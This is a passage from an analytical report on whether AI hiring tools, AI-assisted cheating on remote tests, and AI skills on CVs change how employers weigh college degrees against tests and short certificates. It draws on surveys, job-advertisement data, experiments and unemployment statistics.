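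*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) varied the university named in requests for advice on what salary to ask for. Most models' answers changed little, even when the university was fictional or a fraudulent "diploma mill". But every version of ChatGPT tested except ChatGPT 4 suggested lower salaries for graduates of the University of Phoenix-Online than for graduates of any other university, including the diploma mills. ChatGPT 4 ranked it second lowest. So models may ignore most differences between universities but still penalise graduates of a few with poor reputations, which would hurt people who studied online while working.

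These studies don't establish how much current models reward a degree when they rank entry-level applicants. An employer can influence that through its instructions to the model. If the job advertisement requires a degree and the employer asks the model to find the best match, the model will probably mark down applicants without one.

### When a test can replace a degree

Whether testing displaces the degree depends on how much a test result tells the employer that the degree doesn't. Take the earlier example of 1,000 applicants for a clerical job, in which the test passed two-thirds of suitable applicants and one-third of unsuitable ones. Suppose that half of those who would have failed now use AI to cheat and pass. The shares who are suitable change as follows:

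| What the employer knows | Suitable graduates | Suitable non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | 60% | 45% |
| Passed a test without cheating | 75% | 62% |
| Passed a test on which half of those who would fail cheat | 65% | 51% |
| Passed two separate tests without cheating | 86% | 77% |

If nobody cheats, a non-graduate who passes the test is a slightly better choice than an untested graduate, but cheating on this scale reverses that. It would therefore give employers a reason to go back to relying on degrees, even if they had already paid for the test.

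Applicants can use widely available AI to cheat on remote tests. Micro1 automatically scores each interview for signs of cheating, and applicants needed at least 70% on that score to pass, but the trials didn't measure how much cheating it missed. The tool in Avery and colleagues' study scored only transcripts, which don't show whether an applicant was thinking aloud or reading from a screen. An employer can retest finalists under supervision, which costs little if there are only a few. This protects the employer from hiring a cheat, but cheats may already have taken honest applicants' places in the final round.

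As the earlier example showed, a firm with far more applicants than it needs can gain from a degree requirement even when it has a good test. A second test reduces that gain because, among applicants who pass, it narrows the gap between graduates and non-graduates from 13 points to 9. Non-graduates have the best prospects where the employer needs more people than it can find among graduates, or where the tests are good enough to make the degree nearly irrelevant.

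A rise in applications can push employers towards degree requirements or away from them. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, but the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn figure showing that applications grew 45% in a single year, which many people attribute partly to AI. An employer that reads applications by hand may fall back on a degree requirement to discard most of them, while one that uses an automated interview can handle the extra applicants if enough of them complete it. Large firms that fill the same post hundreds of times are the most likely to find automated interviews worthwhile, but a small firm hiring one receptionist may find it easier to require a degree.

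Large employers can also manage the legal risk of testing more easily, because they can spread the cost of proving that a test relates to the job over many hires. AI scoring doesn't necessarily increase that risk. In Avery and colleagues' study, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on AI scores than on recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. But women were also about 5 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, so an employer that checks only the scores would miss part of the effect. Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, in which results were equal overall but differed by age and salary. A cautious employer may therefore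 still find a degree requirement safer than a test.

Even a good, cheap and lawful test helps people without degrees only if they get to take it. Employers often add an AI interview after their existing filters, as the firm in the Philippines did after its initial screen. If the clerical employer kept its degree requirement and interviewed only the 400 graduates, it would choose better among them but learn nothing about the other 600 applicants. To replace the requirement, it would have to invite all 1,000 applicants to interview before looking at their education.

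## Which credentials gain weight as AI spreads

More American employers expect AI to raise the value of a degree than to lower it. In August 2026, the polling company Gallup and Lumina Foundation surveyed 2,500 people who make hiring decisions in the United States. *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 48% thought AI would make degrees more important over the next five years, while 26% thought it would make them less important. Eighty percent said they would prefer a candidate with a degree whether or not the job required one.

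That preference is much more common than a degree requirement, which appears in just under a fifth of US job advertisements on Indeed. The 80% seems to include employers who would be satisfied with a two-year degree. *In AI Era, Employers Want Workers With Human Skills* (Palmer, 2026) gives results published in December from the same survey, in which 68% said they preferred candidates with a bachelor's degree.

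Lumina Foundation has an interest in these results because it campaigns for college. A sponsor can influence a poll's questions and which answers are publicised, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Lumina also runs programmes on certificates and workforce training, so it has less reason to favour the four-year degree in particular.

An earlier survey suggests that employers' opinions have hardly changed. Gallup surveyed 2,000 US employers in autumn 2025 for *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026), and 74% expected a degree or other credential to be at least as important in five years for getting a good job at their organisation. In August 2026, about three-quarters expected degrees to keep or gain importance, although that question was about the effect of AI. The share preferring a bachelor's degree was 76% in the earlier survey, which asked about jobs that don't require one, and 68% in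 the later one. The difference isn't good evidence of a decline, because the questions may have differed and Gallup drew the earlier sample from a panel of volunteers and adjusted it only for the mix of states.

Employers' reasons fit the signalling view at least as well as the human-capital view. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, told Palmer that employers see the degree as a signal that someone is more likely to think critically and communicate well. Yet only 54% of employers in the autumn 2025 survey said colleges were producing graduates with the skills their business needed, and nearly 70% said recent graduates they had hired needed at least a moderate amount of further training, according to Security Management's *Despite Training and Skill Gaps, U.S. Employers Still Prefer College Graduates*. These answers don't show that the degree taught nothing, because people hired without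 one might have needed even more training.

### Communication before AI tools

When the 2026 survey asked about skills in entry-level recruits, AI came last of the eight on the list. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) gives the share of employers who called each of these skills "very important":

| Skill | Very important |
|---|---|
| Communication | 83% |
| Civil discourse, such as disagreeing politely with a colleague | 69% |
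| Critical thinking | 68% |
| Adaptability | 65% |
| Using AI tools | 30% |

Yet 68% of employers said AI had changed the skills they look for. Those who named AI skills mentioned writing good prompts and checking output for accuracy (Lin, 2026, *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey*). Employers can want recruits to use AI without choosing between applicants on that basis. Brown's explanation is that expertise in today's tools soon goes out of date. If a recruit can learn a tool in a week, the employer has little reason to reject someone who doesn't know it yet.

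By the same reasoning, communication is less decisive than the 83% figure suggests, because 68% of employers said it was easy to find. Critical thinking was the hardest skill to find, with 48% calling it difficult. An employer that wants a degree as evidence of a scarce skill is therefore probably looking for critical thinking, which it could also test for.

The survey results on entry-level hiring are more positive than the payroll records. In the survey, 34% of employers said AI had led them to hire more entry-level staff, 23% said fewer, and 42% saw no effect. But in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations had fallen about 19% behind. Both can be right, because the survey counts employers and the payroll records count workers. If 34 small firms each hired one more beginner and 23 large firms each hired ten fewer, most of the firms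 reporting an effect would report an increase, but there would be 196 fewer jobs. The payroll gap also concerns only the more exposed occupations, while the survey covers all kinds of work, including construction and hospitality.

### From 4% to a third

Estimates of how many entry-level jobs ask for AI skills differ by a factor of about eight. The low figures come from Handshake's *AI and the Workforce Ahead* (2026), which draws on listings from its job platform for students and new graduates. The high figure comes from *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025*, for which the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) asked employers about their own jobs.

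| Source | What it covers | Share with AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | Full-time entry-level listings that mention AI | 4.2% |
| Handshake | Internship listings that mention AI | 10.3% |
| NACE, autumn 2025 | Entry-level jobs that require AI skills, according to employers | About 13% |
| NACE, spring 2026 | The same | More than a third |

Differences between the industries NACE and Handshake cover may explain some of the gap, but they can't plausibly explain all of it. Particle.news' *AI Mentions Soar in Entry-Level Postings as Students Rethink Majors* breaks down Handshake's count by field. Nearly 32% of technology listings mention AI, compared with about 7% in finance and roughly 3% in government, health care and education. Even if every employer in NACE's survey had been a technology company, a count like Handshake's would have reached only 32%. Much of the gap must therefore come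 from the difference between what employers say they require and what they write in advertisements.

The NACE survey also had only 185 respondents. Of these, 142 were NACE members, about a fifth of the members eligible, and employers with plans for AI may have been more likely to reply. Only 28% of respondents said they were looking for early-career recruits who could use AI, lower than the share of jobs that supposedly require it. The gap could arise if a few large recruiters accounted for many of the jobs, but it also suggests that some employers use the word "require" loosely.

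The rise is probably real, even if NACE's near-tripling in six months exaggerates it. The share of Handshake's full-time listings that mention AI nearly doubled in a year, and that count doesn't depend on who answers a survey. But over 95% of them still don't mention it. Outside technology, job listings seldom rule out beginners who lack AI skills, though employers may ask about those skills in interviews.

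### Degrees in AI-exposed jobs and AI jobs

Employers expect AI to make degrees more important, but in the early 2020s fewer of their advertisements required one. The consultancy PwC reported in its 2025 *Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which uses advertisements from many countries, that degree requirements had fallen especially fast in occupations exposed to AI. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of advertisements requiring a degree fell from 66% to 59% in occupations where AI mostly assists workers, and from 53% to 44% in those where it mostly automates tasks.

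This fits poorly with the human-capital view, which predicts that requirements will rise most where AI takes over the most routine work. But it isn't a fair test, because generative AI was in wide use for only the last two of those five years. Staff shortages in many countries could also explain part of the fall. PwC's next report highlighted a different barrier, the senior skills now listed in junior job advertisements (reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*).

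Lightcast's American data seem to show the opposite. Hatton and Milde found that, among jobs that have traditionally gone to graduates, advertisements asking for AI skills were more likely to require a degree than those that didn't. This held in every field except community and social services, where the two shares were almost equal in 2025, at 54.7% and 54.8%.

PwC and Lightcast measure different things. PwC sorts occupations by what AI could do in them, so a payroll clerk's job can count as exposed even if the advertisement never mentions AI. Lightcast counts an advertisement only if it names at least one of more than 300 AI skills. PwC also describes a change over time, whereas Lightcast describes a difference between advertisements that ask for AI skills and those that don't. Degree requirements could therefore be falling in exposed occupations and still be higher in the advertisements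 that ask for AI skills.

Hatton and Milde point out that employers asking for AI skills may be filling more senior or specialised posts, so the higher rate of degree requirements doesn't show that AI skills make employers want degrees. Suppose 70% of senior advertisements and 40% of junior ones require a degree, whether or not they ask for AI skills. If 60% of the AI advertisements are senior but only 30% of the others are, then 58% of the AI advertisements will require a degree, compared with 49% of the others. Hatton and Milde also suggest that employers may be adding AI skills to old job descriptions without reconsidering the degree. In that case, the new requirement raises the barrier, because applicants need AI skills as well as a degree.

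Technology is the exception. Since 2019, degree requirements have fallen for AI engineers and for AI jobs in the field generally, with a clear decline since 2024. Over the same period, they have risen for technology jobs that don't involve AI. We would expect this if employers drop the degree requirement once they can judge expertise more directly. AI engineers can often show an employer working software, though beginners may have nothing comparable.

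Pay in job advertisements tells a similar story. Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023), in *Skills or Degree?*, compared wages in British advertisements:

| What the advertisement asks for | Extra pay offered |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 8% |
| Master's degree | 13% |
| AI skills | 23% |
| PhD | 35% |

Among advertisements for AI jobs, those asking for a degree offered no more than those that didn't. Bone and colleagues take this as evidence that firms value AI skills and experience as much as degrees, or more. But most of the data predate ChatGPT, when AI skills usually meant building machine-learning systems, so a school-leaver who is good with a chatbot shouldn't expect 23% more pay. Advertised wages also don't show how much a skill raises a particular person's pay, because a firm may offer more for a harder job, and the applicant who gets it might have earned more anyway.

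### What recruiters do with AI skills on a CV

An experiment can avoid that problem by changing only the information about AI on a CV. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose which applicant in each pair to invite to an interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Some CVs didn't mention AI, some listed AI skills without proof, and some backed those skills with an online certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

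Listing AI skills raised an applicant's chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. If recruiters had ignored these skills, an applicant who had them would have been chosen half the time over an otherwise similar one who didn't. The increase was largest for software engineers and smallest for graphic designers, and 44% of the recruiters judging designers expressed negative views of AI skills. Certificates added little for applicants who had no other disadvantage.

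Stephany and colleagues also paired less educated applicants with better-educated rivals. For the office job, one applicant had a bachelor's degree and the other had a high-school diploma and a vocational certificate in office administration. The table shows the less educated applicant's odds of an invitation (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one), converted from the study's estimates.

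| AI skills on the less educated applicant's CV | Odds of an invitation, relative to no AI skills |
|---|---|
| Listed without a certificate | 2.5 times |
| LinkedIn certificate | 1.8 times |
| Company certificate | 1.9 times |
| University certificate | 2.8 times |

For an applicant who would otherwise have a one in three chance, multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises it to 58%. Stephany and colleagues conclude that a short university certificate can partly substitute for a missing bachelor's degree and clearly beats an unsupported claim. The result suggests that AI skills can make up for some of the disadvantage, but the evidence that the certificate matters is much weaker. The difference between the certificate's 2.8 and the unsupported claim's 2.5 is well within the margin of error, and the unsupported claim did better than the other two certificates.

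This is good news for people without degrees, since anyone can add a line about AI to a CV, but in Spence's model a claim that takes no effort can't separate able applicants from others. Recruiters in the experiment may have rewarded the claim because few real applicants were making it in 2025, or because their choices had no consequences for them. Employers might give it less weight once everyone makes it, just as employers on Freelancer.com came to rely less on tailored letters and more on work histories. The experiment also made recruiters choose one applicant from each pair, so the advantage would have disappeared if both had listed the same AI skills.

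The result is also less useful for beginners than it looks, because even the younger applicants had three to five years of experience in similar jobs. AI skills may have reassured recruiters about people who could clearly do the rest of the job. Recruiters who often used AI themselves favored applicants with these skills much more than recruiters who rarely did, so an applicant's chances may depend on who reads the CV. Microsoft, which sells AI products, funded the research.

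The experiment is compatible with Gallup's finding that only 30% of employers consider AI tools very important. A recruiter who thinks AI skills matter only a little will still prefer a CV that lists them over an otherwise identical one. Communication skills might well matter more, but a recruiter can't judge them properly until the interview.

### What short certificates are worth

Employers say they value short certificates. In Gallup's autumn 2025 survey, 55% said they often hired people who had completed short training programmes, usually lasting less than a year, and 74% called such training valuable or extremely valuable in new recruits. WGU's *Workforce Decoded* (2026), a survey of 3,147 employers, describes them as increasingly open to short credentials and practical experience, though 68% still considered degrees important. In the same survey, 46% planned to focus more on skills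 than on degrees, and 43% planned to put more emphasis on work experience, internships and apprenticeships. WGU is an online university, so like Lumina it has a stake in the answers.

Their hiring has changed much less, as Rao and colleagues found, and only about one credential in eight clearly pays off for its holder. A certificate that the law or an insurer requires for a job is worth a lot, while one that only records attendance at a course may be worth nothing.

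However, a large trial suggests that showing a certificate can help some people. Susan Athey and Emil Palikot studied more than 800,000 people who had finished courses on Coursera, an online learning platform, in 2022 and 2023. Most lived in developing countries and had no degree. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be encouraged and helped to post their certificate on LinkedIn. Among about 40,000 people whose profiles were checked a year later, those who had received the encouragement were 6% more likely to report a new job.

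Everyone in the trial had already taken a course, so the difference can't come from what the course taught. This is fairly direct evidence that certificates work as a signal. However, people who had just added a certificate to their LinkedIn profile may have been more likely to keep it up to date, and so to report a new job they would have found anyway. The effect was larger for people with weaker job prospects, which fits the idea that employers learn most from a certificate when they know little else about an applicant. But a 6% better chance of a new job is a modest gain, and it may not carry over to American employers, who receive many applications from graduates.

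### Whether a degree still gets people in

Employers' preference for graduates hasn't made it easy for new graduates to find work that uses their degree. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), 5.2% of recent graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree) were unemployed in the third quarter of 2026. That was down from 5.6% in March 2026 but still above the 3.6% of March 2019. Underemployment, the share working in occupations that usually don't require a degree, edged up to 42.5%.

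If we apply the 42.5% to graduates who have a job, then of every 100 recent graduates in the labour force:

- About 5 are unemployed.
- About 40 work in an occupation that usually doesn't require a degree.
- About 55 work in one that usually does.

AI can't be the main reason that about 40% of recent graduates are underemployed, because the rate has been close to 40% or higher since 1990. AI also didn't start the worsening of graduates' unemployment relative to other workers. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) shows that recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers in general, and that this reversed in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. By June 2026 the gap was the widest on record. Many graduates still blame AI, while economists are less certain (Gaines, 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*).

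To judge what a degree is worth, it is better to compare young graduates with young people who don't have degrees than with workers in general, most of whom have years of experience. Fairlie and Wu (2026) did this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using official survey data for June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for their first jobs. Because graduates' unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, they compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers.

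The study found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them added nearly 2 percentage points to the graduates' rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The study doesn't rule out an effect of AI on graduates' careers. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but settled for bar work counts as employed, so that kind of harm would show up in underemployment figures instead.

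The job market for people without degrees has been mixed as well. Palmer mentions recent headlines about a boom for them. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees. The institute, an American think tank, takes this as a sign that AI is probably not behind the weak market, because young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. However, unemployment could rise in both groups even if AI directly affected only graduates, because graduates who missed out on trainee jobs might take work that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

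A degree seems to help people get hired quickly less than it used to. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reported in late 2025 that young graduates were finding jobs at about the same rate as young people who had only finished high school, after decades of finding them faster. Once hired, graduates still kept their jobs longer and earned more. The similar hiring rates may partly reflect graduates holding out for better jobs, so they don't mean that employers treat the two groups equally.

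Even if a degree becomes a less reliable way into graduate work, people without one can still be shut out of jobs. Of every 100 graduates, 40 are underemployed and competing for jobs that people without degrees could do, and most employers say they would rather hire the graduate. An applicant with only a high-school diploma may lose out on such a job even if the advertisement didn't ask for a degree.
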